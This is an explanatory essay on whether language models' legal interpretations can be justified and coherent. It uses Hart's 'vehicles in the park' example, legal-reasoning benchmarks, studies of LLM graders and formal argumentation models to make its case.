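# Can a Language Model's Legal Interpretation Be Justified and Coherent? Standards from Research on Legal Argument

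## What is being judged, and by which standards

Legal interpretation is the process of settling what a legal text means, usually to apply it to a case. Judges, lawyers and officials do it daily, and so does anyone who reads a sign and wonders whether it applies to them. Since about 2023 they have had help from language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text themselves. A language model can list the possible readings of a clause, argue for one of them and draft the judgment. Its output (the text it returns, including any reasons it states) often reads like the work of a competent lawyer. But it can read that way without being good legal work, and disputed cases have no agreed answer to check it against.

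Lawyers often reserve the word "interpretation" for texts whose meaning is in doubt. Janeček and Sartor (2026) explain in *Legal interpretation and AI* that the doubt may come from loose wording. It may also arise when the obvious reading is clear but leads to a result that is undesirable or that the legislator probably did not intend.

### The park and the bicycle

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart published an example that lawyers still argue about, a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart used it to answer the legal realists of his day, who thought that rules settle far less than they appear to. Hart argued that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and around it a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, in which he included bicycles. Lon Fuller responded with the example of a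 working military truck mounted on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule excludes it, and he held that nobody can tell without asking what the rule is for.

Hart's and Fuller's positions rest on ordinary meaning and purpose, two interpretive canons (recognised grounds for reading a text one way). Janeček and Sartor set the two against each other in the example of little Tom, who wants to ride his small bicycle in the park. The park guardian argues that "vehicle" ordinarily covers any means of transport that can carry a person. Tom's side argues that the rule exists so that people can enjoy the park in peace and safety, which a small child's bicycle hardly threatens. Both arguments are plausible, which makes this a hard case, meaning that competent lawyers disagree and there is no agreed answer to check against.

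Legal training does not remove disagreement about what a word covers. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) put questions about word meaning to American judges, law students and ordinary people. The groups answered in strikingly similar ways, but people within each group disagreed, for instance on whether a canoe is a vehicle. Reference works did little to resolve the disagreement. People who relied on a dictionary definition tended towards broad readings, on which roller skates are vehicles, while people who relied on records of actual word use kept to typical examples such as cars.

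People's judgments about whether someone has broken a rule can also depend on more than its words and purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, gave volunteers a restaurant's rule against dogs and its purpose, to spare customers a nuisance. Of those asked about a guide dog, 48% said that it broke the rule. For a quiet dog that passed for a toy in a customer's purse, the figure was 90%. Participants rated both animals as clearly dogs and as about equally unlikely to bother anyone, so neither the text nor the stated purpose explains the gap. Presumably people gave weight to the needs of the guide dog's owner, which the rule never mentioned.

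Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge must deliver a judgment even where the law has a gap. Anyone testing a language model on such a case has no agreed answer to compare with the model's. Testers instead rely on authoritative precedents, where some exist, or on how persuasive a panel of people finds the output.

### How a language model produces a legal answer

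A language model predicts text. *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?* (Prakken, 2024) gives the example of the words "Johan Cruijff was born in", which a language model will probably continue with "Amsterdam" because those words often occur together in its training texts, not because it looks up his birthplace. The model adds the predicted word to the text and predicts the next one, and it repeats this step to produce an answer of several pages. Legal writing is full of definitions, exceptions and appeals to purpose, so a good prediction of how a legal text continues will contain them too. It may also cite a case that never existed, because legal arguments usually have a citation at that point.

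Language models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Prakken asked ChatGPT six times who had supervised his doctorate and got different names each time, never the right ones. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) ran each prompt about what counts as a vehicle 100 times because they considered the spread of replies better evidence of ordinary meaning than any single reply.

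Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, distinguish the language model from the chatbot, the product a company builds around it. For legal questions, one important addition a product can make is retrieval, in which a search program fetches statutes, cases or commentary and gives them to the language model along with the question. This helps because much legal material is neither in the training texts nor free on the web, but the answer then depends on what the search picked. Answers can also still contain inventions. Prakken cites a 2024 test in which commercial legal tools with retrieval gave false or invented material in 17% to 33% of their answers. Those tools are now old, so the figure should not be read as a current error rate.

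Many products also have the language model write out intermediate steps before it concludes. The model then predicts its conclusion from text that includes these steps, which often improves the conclusion. Some products show the user the steps, while others hide them or show a summary. A reader who sees a final list of reasons therefore cannot assume that those reasons produced the answer. Faithfulness is the match between the stated reasons and what actually produced the answer.

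### What the chatbot answered

Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking how to interpret "vehicle" in the park rule and whether the ban includes bicycles and children's bikes. According to the output, which they print with some omissions, "vehicle" is a fuzzy word whose reading depends on the problem the rule is meant to prevent. If the worry is collisions with pedestrians, the ban includes bicycles. If it is damage to the grass, the ban may include them. If it is noise, fumes or engines, the rule probably means motor vehicles only. The output also includes the points that many traffic codes define a bicycle as a vehicle and that signs and layout may show the intended scope.

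It counts a child's bicycle as a bicycle, but adds that many parks informally tolerate small children riding slowly. It ends with two readings. The "safe, most defensible" reading prohibits all bicycles, including children's, unless something expressly allows them. Under the "most likely intent" reading, the answer depends on the park, since many parks' rules are meant to cover only cars and motorbikes, though those rules should then be worded "no motor vehicles".

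This is useful advice to a parent, but it is incomplete as an interpretation because the two readings answer different questions. The "safe" reading is what a cautious rider should assume to avoid trouble, but avoiding trouble is not a reason to think the rule covers the bicycle. The "most likely intent" is such a reason, but it depends on facts about the park that nobody supplied. The output also gives no argument for ranking the cautious reading as more defensible. The guardian at the gate, who has to let Tom in or turn him away, would still have to decide which consideration matters more and why.

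### From expert systems to language models

Exact accounts of how one legal argument beats another come from AI and Law, the research field that builds formal models and computer systems for legal reasoning. A formal model describes a kind of legal reasoning as exact rules that a person or a program can apply step by step. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to a 1970 proposal by Buchanan and Headrick to study legal reasoning by computer modelling. Early expert systems stored law as if-then rules; a well-known one from 1986 put British nationality law into a logic program. For the park, such a system would hold the rule "x is prohibited in the park IF x is a vehicle", but a person would still have to decide whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Either the officer enters the answer on the spot, or the engineer adds the rule "x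 is a vehicle IF x is a bicycle" in advance. If the engineer adds the rule, he has decided Tom's case before Tom arrives, and the officer will find it hard to make an exception.

A logically consistent set of rules cannot contain two incompatible readings, so researchers turned to systems that build arguments for both sides. HYPO, a program for American trade secrets law, cited the most similar precedent for one side, distinguished it and cited a counterexample for the other, then distinguished the counterexample. Later researchers attached purposes and values to the facts of cases, and from the mid-1990s the field had a general method for computing which arguments survive when some attack others. Arguments in these systems are defeasible, meaning that each supports its conclusion unless a strong enough counter-argument appears. People had to enter the legal knowledge by hand, and successes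 stayed small. Language models have largely removed that obstacle and can produce arguments on almost any legal question with little effort, but nobody can inspect their process rule by rule, as one could with the older systems.

### Three standards

A legal conclusion is justified if the reasons stated for it support it and survive objections, so a correct guess alone is not justified. Prakken discusses a 2016 program that predicted from the words of judgments whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and was right 79% of the time. In follow-up research, the word combination that best predicted a violation was "district prosecution office", which no judge could give as a reason for finding one.

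Coherence is mutual support among rules, decisions and values. It requires more than consistency, which is only the absence of contradiction. Suppose a town bans bicycles from its park because of collisions but allows faster electric scooters. People can obey both rules, so the rules are consistent, but the reason for banning bicycles is also a reason to ban the scooters. In everyday use, "coherent" describes how a text reads, which is a weaker standard because an opinion can read well but fit badly with the rest of the law. Posner and Saran (2026) use the word in this everyday sense in *Judge AI*, when they report that language models wrote brief opinions any lawyer would see as "coherent and familiar".

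Public reason-giving means giving the people bound by a decision reasons they can examine and contest. Linna and Linna treat it as a working requirement of a legitimate legal system, in which the public and, through the appeal courts, the parties must be able to scrutinise every step.

An output can meet one of these standards and fail another. Take one that bans Tom's bicycle on the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" and answers the argument from purpose with a record of small cyclists running into walkers. Against the objections raised so far, the ban is justified. A page later, however, the same by-laws set a speed limit for bicycles on the park's paths, which would have no work to do if bicycles could not enter. The ban fails on coherence. (Once Tom's parents notice the speed limit they have a new objection, and the justification is in trouble as well. But somebody had to look.)

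Conversely, a result can cohere with the law even when the reason given for it is worthless. For example, an output might admit the bicycle, in line with the speed limit and every earlier decision, on the ground that families from Tom's postcode usually win.

The parents might instead receive a notice saying that a bicycle is a vehicle because it has wheels. They can point to the pushchairs all over the park and appeal. Public reason-giving has worked here even though the justification is bad, because the notice let the parents see that it was bad. If the town had kept a flawless argument in its files and sent them only a fine with a code number, they would have had no reasoning to challenge.

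### What the output is for

How strictly each standard applies depends on how people use the text. The least demanding use is to help with a question of meaning. In 2024 a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of terms in an insurance contract and, later, in the federal sentencing guidelines. In the insurance case, the court's holding had already made his analysis unnecessary (Colorado Lawyer 2026), so the chatbots' replies did not decide who won. Waldon and colleagues advise judges against asking a chatbot directly what a term means, but would let them use one as a "dialectical partner" to find arguments they have missed. An output can be one-sided, or even partly wrong, and still be useful for that purpose, because only the reasons the judge finally adopts must hold up. The recorded answer about the park would be fairly useful in this role, since it lists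 purposes that a hurried reader might not have separated.

A draft judgment must meet stricter demands than advice, because its sentences become the court's reasons once a judge signs it. Courts in Buenos Aires already use ChatGPT to draft rulings. Posner and Saran tested a similar task by giving GPT-4o, now an old system, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent favoured the conviction and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o followed precedent and disregarded sympathy, which had no legal relevance, whereas the judges, on average, discounted precedent and leaned towards the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge, since law students had decided much as it did. All three standards apply to the text of a draft itself, and coherence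 matters more than it does for advice, because later courts may have to follow the ruling. The recorded park answer would fail as a draft because it does not reach a decision.

Automated decisions bind people without anyone reviewing the output first, which was already a danger with rule-based systems. Prakken describes a rule that barred late applications for benefits unless the applicant had a reasonable excuse. The designers of one system defined "reasonable excuse" as being no more than seven days late. That reading accepts an applicant who forgot for a week but rejects one who spent eight days in hospital. Prakken objects that the choice belonged to judges, who would often look at the circumstances. A language model could take the hospital stay into account, but it might also read the same phrase differently for the next applicant. Janeček and Sartor urge extreme caution about using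 language models for automated decisions, and imagine Tom being fined by a system that has interpreted "vehicles" to include children's bikes without human input. Many legal systems require officials to give reasons for such a decision. If nobody reviewed the fine, Tom's parents could contest only the reasons in the output.

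## A justified answer and a correct answer

The easiest way to test a language model on law is to compare its answers with a key, such as a court's decision or a professor's solution. An answer that matches the key is correct by that measure, but it may still be unjustified if it rests on bad reasons.

### Two parts of a justification

In the early 1970s the Polish legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski divided the justification of a judicial decision into two parts. A decision has internal justification if it follows from the premises the judge used. It has external justification if the judge can also defend those premises. The guardian's argument against Tom's bicycle shows the difference:

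1. No vehicle may enter the park.
2. Any means of transport that can carry a person is a vehicle.
3. Tom's bicycle is a means of transport that can carry a person.
4. So Tom's bicycle may not enter the park.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is internally justified. But Tom's parents can replace the second premise with "only things with a motor are vehicles under this rule" and conclude, just as rigorously, that the rule does not keep Tom out. Both arguments are internally justified, yet they contradict each other. To win, the guardian has to defend his second premise, for instance by showing how people ordinarily use the word "vehicle". *Legal Adjudication, Material Corecctness, and Moral Objectivity* (Rodríguez, 2024) quotes Wróblewski's view that this part of the work "could hardly be reduced to formal techniques".

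The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy built the distinction into a theory of legal argumentation. For internal justification, he wanted judges to write out the intermediate steps until nobody disputes that the words fit the facts. An output that goes straight from "no vehicles" to "no bicycles" fails this test because it omits the only disputed premise. For external justification, he sorted the ways of defending a premise into six groups, including interpretation, precedent and factual evidence. *Alexy’s procedural approach to legal justification* summarizes his account, in which a conclusion is justified if its proponent has convinced an opponent in a dialogue that obeys certain rules. The two look for shared premises from which the conclusion follows. Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a hard case, because Tom's parents may never accept the guardian's premise. But an external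 justification still has to answer someone who rejects the premise.

Some theorists hold that easy cases need only internal justification. Rodríguez replies that they confuse two senses of "justified". In the weak sense, a conclusion is justified if it follows from some premises, so a hard case is no harder to justify than an easy one, because the judge can choose premises that yield the result. In the strong sense, the premises must also be correct, so even in an easy case the judge must defend them, including the claim that the case is easy. The argument for removing Fuller's memorial truck, for example, is valid, but its premise that the rule covers everything people call a vehicle is open to question.

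Internal justification can fail as well, even for judges. In the war-crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, some judges voted to reverse the conviction although their written reasons supported affirming it. Whether or not reversal was correct, their reasons did not justify it. The judges had only an hour, so the mismatches may have been slips.

A valid argument from false premises can also have a true conclusion. Suppose a court bans bicycles from the park because cyclists have injured walkers. If a model answered that bicycles are banned because they have engines, its answer would match the court's and get full marks on a test of outcomes. The same test would give no credit for a good argument that Tom should be let in.

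### What the early experiments tested

Prakken (2024), in *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI*, reviewed early experiments on systems up to GPT-4. He asked which reasoning ability each study tested, which account of reasoning it used, and whether it tested that ability directly or through a proxy. He also asked how the researchers worded their prompts, how systematic and objective the evaluation was, and what the study compared.

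Some studies had language models draft documents. In one, mock jurors read complaints in cryptocurrency cases. They found the allegations proven in 80% of cases when ChatGPT had written the complaint and 88% when a lawyer had. This measures how convincing a complaint is, which is at best a proxy for the quality of its argument. Other studies used exams. In 2023 ChatGPT passed four law school exams, though near the bottom of each class, and the professors who marked them found it poor at arguing why a rule applied to the facts. Prakken calls exam success "only a rough proxy" for legal reasoning, because knowledge of the law is enough to answer many questions.

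The remaining studies did test reasoning explicitly, but nearly always in a simple form, where the language model had to apply given rules to given facts. One study tested GPT-3 on tax provisions and cases with a single right answer. Its accuracy ranged from 38% to 74% depending on the prompt, and it did worse on invented statutes full of meaningless terms, where it could not rely on remembered law. In another study, ChatGPT did rather well when it only had to answer yes or no, but the reasoning it gave was poor.

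In Wróblewski's terms, these were mostly tests of internal justification. The researchers supplied the premises or chose cases where nobody would dispute them. No test explicitly examined whether a language model could defend the premise that a bicycle is a vehicle against an argument from the rule's purpose. Prakken regards rule application of this kind as far too simple to be a full account of legal argument.

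He also explains why language models are harder to evaluate than the older systems. With an expert system, a tester can examine three things: the knowledge that people entered, the mechanism that reasons with it, and the output. With a language model the knowledge and the mechanism are hard to examine, so testers usually judge only the output, which is in ordinary language and may itself need interpreting. Prakken therefore suggested using the formal models of AI and Law as standards for outputs. (Whether the stated reasons must also be the ones that produced the answer is a separate question, which he raises too.)

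Results on the old kinds of test have since improved greatly. LegalBench, a collection of tasks that Prakken reviewed, consists largely of clear cases with objectively correct answers. Claude Fable 5 leads the October 2026 leaderboard, Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), with 88.6%, and the top ten systems are within two points of each other. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), such a score shows that a language model can reason about a clear legal question once someone has done the lawyer's work of preparing it. Exam marks have risen too. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that law professors at the University of Maryland graded GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their students and gave it marks from A+ to B+. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had earned A+ to B.

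The bigger change is that testers now mark the parts of an answer separately. *PLawBench* (2026), for example, scores the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes, so a tester can check whether the scores for reasoning and conclusion are correlated.

### Good reasoning without better predictions

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, ran this check on recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention protects. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts from the Court's judgments, which averaged about 5,000 words per case, and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. They asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

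The Court decides such cases in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. One prompt left the choice of method to GPT-5.4. Another contained an expert's description of the four steps. For the last prompt, GPT-5.4 worked out a method from the Court's official guide to Article 10 and then applied it.

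Three senior law students rated outputs on 22 cases. They compared each step with the Court's assessment and scored how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. Three language models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) graded outputs by the same scheme.

| Prompt | Accuracy of prediction | Students' mark for reasoning | Language models' mark for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
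| No guidance | 0.82 | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert's four steps | 0.77 | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Official guide | 0.77 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Always answering "violation" | 0.77 | none | none |

The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would be right 77% of the time without giving any reasons. GPT-5.4 matched that figure with two of the prompts and beat it by one case with the third, which contained no guidance and got the lowest marks for reasoning from both groups of graders. Across all the rated outputs, the correlation between the quality of the reasoning and a correct prediction was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Outputs with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for reasoning, and those with wrong ones averaged 4.20.

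This is a small study of one article and one language model. Most marks were near the top of the scale and few predictions were wrong, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest relation between the marks and whether the predictions were correct. About half of the cases may also have been in GPT-5.4's training texts. But the comparison with the program that always answers "violation" does not depend on that relation, and it shows that an accuracy of 77% on these cases is no evidence of legal reasoning.

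Raina and colleagues describe the outputs as "structurally complete but substantively shallow". The outputs were structurally complete because nearly all of them contained all four steps. Even without guidance, GPT-5.4 included 96% of the steps, presumably because its training texts contain many examples of the Court's method.

*Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, is the clearest example of what they mean by shallow. With the expert's steps in the prompt, GPT-5.4 analysed at length whether the interference had a basis in law. It concluded that the material "strongly supports a finding" that the interference had none, then moved on to the next step. The Court always decides this point, because an unlawful interference is already a violation. The output kept the premise without drawing the conclusion that there was a violation, which is a failure of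 internal justification.

The premise was also weak because it relied on a lower Turkish court's ruling that Türkiye's Constitutional Court had overturned. In fairness to GPT-5.4, the input did not include the fact that the parties did not dispute the legal basis, which was the Court's reason for accepting it. On proportionality, the Court accepted that photocopies differ from published books, because outside messages can be hidden among large numbers of loose pages and prison staff cannot reasonably check them all. The outputs discussed proportionality under the right heading but missed this practical point, which decided the issue, and they got 2 out of 5 for the step.

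### From exams to real cases

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *LEXam*, with 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. The open questions come with professors' model answers and notes on the expected reasoning. In the long version of the paper, *LEXAM* (2025, since updated), GPT-5 has the highest score on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100. There are no student scores to compare this with, and newer systems have replaced GPT-5.

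The multiple-choice part includes an experiment on correct answers with incomplete grounds. Each question gives five legal statements, and each option names a combination of them. When the researchers raised the number of options from 4 to 32 and kept the questions the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so the longest version lists them all, and a model has to judge every statement correctly to be sure of the answer. With four options, judging one or two statements correctly is often enough to rule out the other options. Nearly half of Gemini's correct answers in the four-option version therefore seem to have rested on an incomplete or partly mistaken view of the law. Guessing explains some of this, since a guess succeeds 25% of the time with four options and about 3% of the time with 32. In the updated results, GPT-5.2 has the highest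 score with 16 options, 52.5%.

*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether exam marks carry over to real disputes. It tests 28 language models, some of them the same system at different settings, on 861 exam questions and 276 tasks drawn from 56 Chinese judgments. For each of 138 legal issues, a model must defend the court's treatment of the issue in one task and attack it in another, on the same facts. A model gets no marks for predicting the outcome, because the prompt fixes the side to argue. Marks depend on whether the cited law addresses the issue, whether the answer keeps to the assigned side and the given facts, and whether the conclusion follows from the law and facts cited.

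Language models that did well on the exams mostly did well on the cases too, with a correlation of 0.82, but exam scores predicted smaller differences less reliably. Running GPT-5.5 at high rather than medium reasoning effort raised its exam score by 8.3 points but its case score by only 1.8.

The errors that Han and colleagues list fit Wróblewski's distinction quite well. Some answers drew a conclusion from an abstract rule without connecting the rule to the facts, which is an internal failure. Others cited law that was irrelevant, outdated or too broad, or added facts that were not in the prompt, so their premises had no support. One task was to defend a court's refusal to order a second expert appraisal in a medical malpractice dispute. Qwen3 235B answered that the original appraisers had reviewed all the outpatient and emergency records and had analysed causation item by item, none of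 which was in the prompt. The answer still got 4 out of 4 for its citation and 3 for its argument, but only 1 for keeping to the facts. It would have been a decent defence of the court if those facts had been true.

### Language models as graders

Marking thousands of written answers by hand is expensive, so most of these tests use language models as graders. Models can grade exams well. *LEXAM* had three legal experts mark 50 answers and compared each expert in turn with a panel of three language models. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, the panel's mark was closer than the expert's to the average of the other two experts' marks. The panel's mark is the lowest of the three models' marks, which limits the effect of one generous grader. *GPBam* (2026), a test built on German public-law exams, takes the middle mark of three instead.

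Han and colleagues found that automatic marks agreed with human marks much less on arguments about real cases (a correlation of 0.31) than on exam answers (0.91). Two practising lawyers marked the case answers independently and agreed with each other moderately well (0.56 to 0.68 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). Disagreement between the lawyers therefore does not fully explain the low correlation, although they marked answers to only ten tasks.

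Such differences can reverse a ranking. On those ten tasks, the automatic grader gave GPT-5.4 Mini 91.7 points and Gemini 3 Flash 70.8, while the lawyers gave them 76.7 and 82.5. The grader was GPT-5.5, which is related to GPT-5.4 Mini. Han and colleagues hid the systems' names but could not rule out that the grader favoured a familiar style.

Raina and colleagues also found weak agreement between language models and students. Each model's marks for comprehensiveness had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The three models agreed with each other more than the students did, and Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent graders but no substitute for people. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students' marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.09 after correction for chance. The researchers attribute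 this low figure to nearly all the marks being high. If high marks make the students' agreement look poor, they must also lower the correlation between the students and the models.

The most likely reason for the gap between exams and cases is that they require different kinds of grading. An exam grader can check whether an answer contains the points in a reference answer, but a grader of legal argument has to judge whether a premise is defensible. That is the same ability the test was meant to measure.

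### The case for scoring outcomes

These difficulties are the best argument for going back to judging systems by outcomes. A court's decision is public and fixed, while different markers may give the same reasoning different marks. One could also argue that the parties care mainly about who wins, and that a system that predicted court decisions almost perfectly in many kinds of case would surely have learned something about the law.

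This is right for some purposes. A client deciding whether to sue wants to know how the court will rule, and a forecast with a good record is useful even without reasons. Checking outcomes also catches fluent arguments for results no court would reach. But an accuracy figure means little without a comparison to a trivial rule, and the average can hide which side the errors go against. The program that always answers "violation" would be wrong in all five cases where the state had acted within its rights.

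The court did ban the bicycle, but in a hard case like this one, it had to give reasons for its claim that the ban was the right reading of the rule. Scoring a language model by outcomes assumes that this claim is correct, so a model that copied the court's mistakes would score better than one that avoided them.

Not all judgments about reasons are a matter of taste. Anyone can check whether a cited provision exists and whether a fact is in the record. In Raina and colleagues' study, every paragraph number that GPT-5.4 cited was real, though it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13. People can often check whether a conclusion follows from its premises too, as *Tergek* shows. They disagree more about whether a disputed premise is good enough, but even on that question the two Chinese lawyers agreed well beyond chance.

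However, grading the reasoning can also turn into outcome scoring. The law students compared each step with what the Court had written, so they could mark down a sound argument just because the Court had not used it. The paired tasks in *LEGALSCOPE* are better in this respect, because an answer that attacks the court's ruling can still earn full marks.

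## Arguments for an interpretation and how they are defeated

The guardian's case against Tom depends on a disputed premise about what "vehicle" covers, and Wróblewski thought that formal techniques could do little to defend such premises. In *Argumentation in AI and law*, Sartor disagrees. He says that lawyers treated this part of justification as informal because they assumed all formal reasoning is deductive, and that AI and Law has since built formal models of defeasible argument. These models can show which conclusions to accept once people have put forward conflicting arguments, but not whether a premise is true. By this standard, an interpretation is justified if the argument for it survives the arguments that attack it.

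### Canons as argument schemes

In 1991 Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers distinguished eleven interpretive canons, which Janeček and Sartor list. Besides ordinary meaning and purpose, they include technical meaning, precedent, history and the legislator's intention. Douglas Walton, Fabrizio Macagno and Giovanni Sartor later treated canons as argument schemes, which are standard patterns of defeasible argument with blanks to fill in. For the park, the ordinary-meaning scheme runs like this:

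1. If counting bicycles as vehicles fits ordinary language, then "vehicle" in the rule includes bicycles.
2. Counting bicycles as vehicles fits ordinary language.
3. So "vehicle" in the rule includes bicycles.

The guardian then applies the word to Tom's case, concluding that because his machine is a bicycle, it is a vehicle and has to stay out.

The first premise is the canon, and the second is a factual claim about English. Tom's parents can dispute the factual claim, perhaps by pointing out that hardly anyone calls a child's bicycle a vehicle. They can rebut the argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion on another ground, such as the rule's purpose. They can also undercut it by denying that the canon applies here. For example, if the by-laws define a vehicle as anything with a motor, the word's ordinary use no longer matters.

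Sartor illustrates undercutting with a driver, Lisa, who did 80 km/h where the limit is 50. The usual fine is 100 euros. Lisa argues that she had to speed to prevent a greater harm, and that the law makes an exception for necessity. The counterargument is that this exception does not cover people who are late for a business meeting. It removes Lisa's excuse without giving a new reason to fine her, so the original argument for the fine succeeds.

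Each scheme comes with critical questions, the standard challenges that anyone making that type of argument must answer. For an argument from ordinary meaning, one would ask whether people use the word this way and whether the text gives it a special sense. A tester can put these questions to a language model without knowing which reading is right, so they are useful in hard cases.

### Which arguments survive

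A method that goes back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung sorts arguments by looking only at which ones attack which. Every argument gets one of three labels:

- It is *in* if all its attackers are out. An argument without attackers is therefore in.
- It is *out* if at least one of its attackers is in.
- Otherwise it is *undecided*.

Labelling starts with the arguments that have no attackers and works outwards until the first two rules yield no new labels.

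Argument A is the guardian's argument from ordinary meaning. Argument B, for Tom, is that "vehicle" excludes children's bicycles because the rule exists to keep the park peaceful and safe, and children's bicycles hardly threaten this. A and B have incompatible conclusions, so each attacks the other. A is in only if B is out, and B is out only if A is in. Neither label can be assigned first, so both arguments are undecided.

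Sartor treats such a stalemate slightly differently. He considers every way of labelling the arguments in or out that obeys the rules. Here there are two, since either argument can be in if the other is out. He calls an argument justified if it is in under every such labelling and "merely defensible" if it is in under only some. A and B are both merely defensible, so neither side wins under his method either.

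The methods differ when rival arguments lead to the same result. Suppose the police know that Lisa was driving at either 80 or 90 km/h but cannot establish which. Sartor counts the fine as justified because she owes it either way. Under the more cautious method, the two claims about her speed remain undecided, and so does the fine.

Someone has to rank the arguments to break the stalemate over Tom's bicycle. Suppose B is stronger, because the values behind the rule favour purpose over wording in this case. A weaker argument cannot defeat a stronger one, so A's attack on B fails while B's attack on A succeeds, which makes B in and A out. Janeček and Sartor reach the same result in their version of the example, where they simply assume that the purpose argument is stronger.

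The guardian now produces the park's accident book, which shows that small children on bicycles have repeatedly knocked walkers over. This is argument C, and it attacks B's factual premise that children's bicycles hardly threaten anyone. If nobody answers C, it is in, so B is out. B was A's only attacker, so A is in again.

| Arguments put forward | A (ordinary meaning) | B (purpose) | C (accident book) |
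|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, unranked | undecided | undecided | |
| A and B, with B stronger | out | in | |
| A, B and C, with B stronger than A | in | out | in |

B's high rank does not matter against C, because the ranking compares two canons and C is about whether children on bicycles hurt people. The accident book defeats B if it outweighs the evidence for B's factual premise. If the parents had equally good evidence that accidents were rare, all three arguments would be undecided.

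The parents might also reply that the accidents all happened before the town separated the cycle path from the footpath. That reply would change the labels again, with C out, B in and A out. A label therefore holds only for the arguments that people have put forward so far. If an output omits the accident book, a reader can label its arguments correctly and still reach the wrong result.

The guardian cannot tell from an undecided argument whether to open the gate. The law usually deals with this through a burden of proof, so the side that has to establish a point loses if it fails. Tom may ride in if the guardian has to establish that the rule covers his bicycle, but he stays out if he has to establish an exemption.

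An experiment by Martinez, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, suggests that conflicting canons are not always evenly matched. He took 180 disputes in which a judge had followed one canon over another and asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people how they read the words at issue. About three-quarters of them tended to agree on a reading in a given case, and the court had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. Agreement about a reading does not show that the argument for it is stronger, but it does mean that a language model that treats every conflict of canons as a tie will often miss that most readers favor one reading.

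### The chatbot's two readings

ChatGPT gives arguments for both sides in its answer about the park. It uses the canons of ordinary meaning and purpose, and also technical meaning when it mentions traffic codes. But it does not rank these arguments or attack any of their premises, so a reader would label them all undecided. The two readings at the end are therefore tied, although ChatGPT calls one the "most defensible".

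The output also lists several purposes the rule might have, and they do not all lead to the same result, so somebody has to find out why the town made the rule. If the purposes all led to the same result, Sartor's method would justify that result without anyone having to choose a purpose.

For a parent who wants advice, "undecided" can be the right answer, and it is better than an interpretation chosen without a reason. The output would be more useful if it also listed the facts that could settle the question. This one lists some of them, but not whether children on bicycles have hurt anyone.

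### Evidence of ordinary meaning

The second premise of the guardian's argument is a claim about how people use a word, and the usual sources for such claims leave a judge a lot of choice. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) gives the example of a Florida judge who struck down the US mask mandate for public transport in 2022. She found two dictionary senses of "sanitation", cleaning something and keeping it clean. Only the second would include masks, and her search of recorded usage suggested that the first was more common. Two later analyses of the same question came to the opposite conclusion.

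Some scholars and judges hope that language models will provide better evidence. In 2024 Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed "generative interpretation" for contracts. As Janeček and Sartor describe it, a court gives a language model the contract and other evidence of what the parties meant, then asks it a structured series of questions. The court can use the replies to estimate how ambiguous a term is, fill gaps in the contract and see how much a piece of evidence changes the reading. Arbel and Hoffman argue that this method would cost little and that others could repeat it.

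Waldon and colleagues describe in detail two concurring opinions in which Judge Newsom tried chatbots. A judge writes a concurring opinion to add his own reasons for a result he agrees with. The first case, *Snell*, was about a man who had sunk a trampoline into the ground for a family. A girl hurt her face on its wooden surround, and the insurer denied coverage because the policy covered only "landscaping". After spending hours with dictionaries and other sources, Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts. ChatGPT replied that it can, because the installation deliberately changes the look and use of an outdoor space. Google's chatbot gave a less definite answer.

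Newsom concluded that using chatbots in this way deserved "a pretty firm 'maybe'". He thought they were best suited to showing how people use a word, and less suited to deciding whether it fits particular facts. The court did not need an answer, because Snell had ticked "no" on his insurance application to a question about whether he built recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy.

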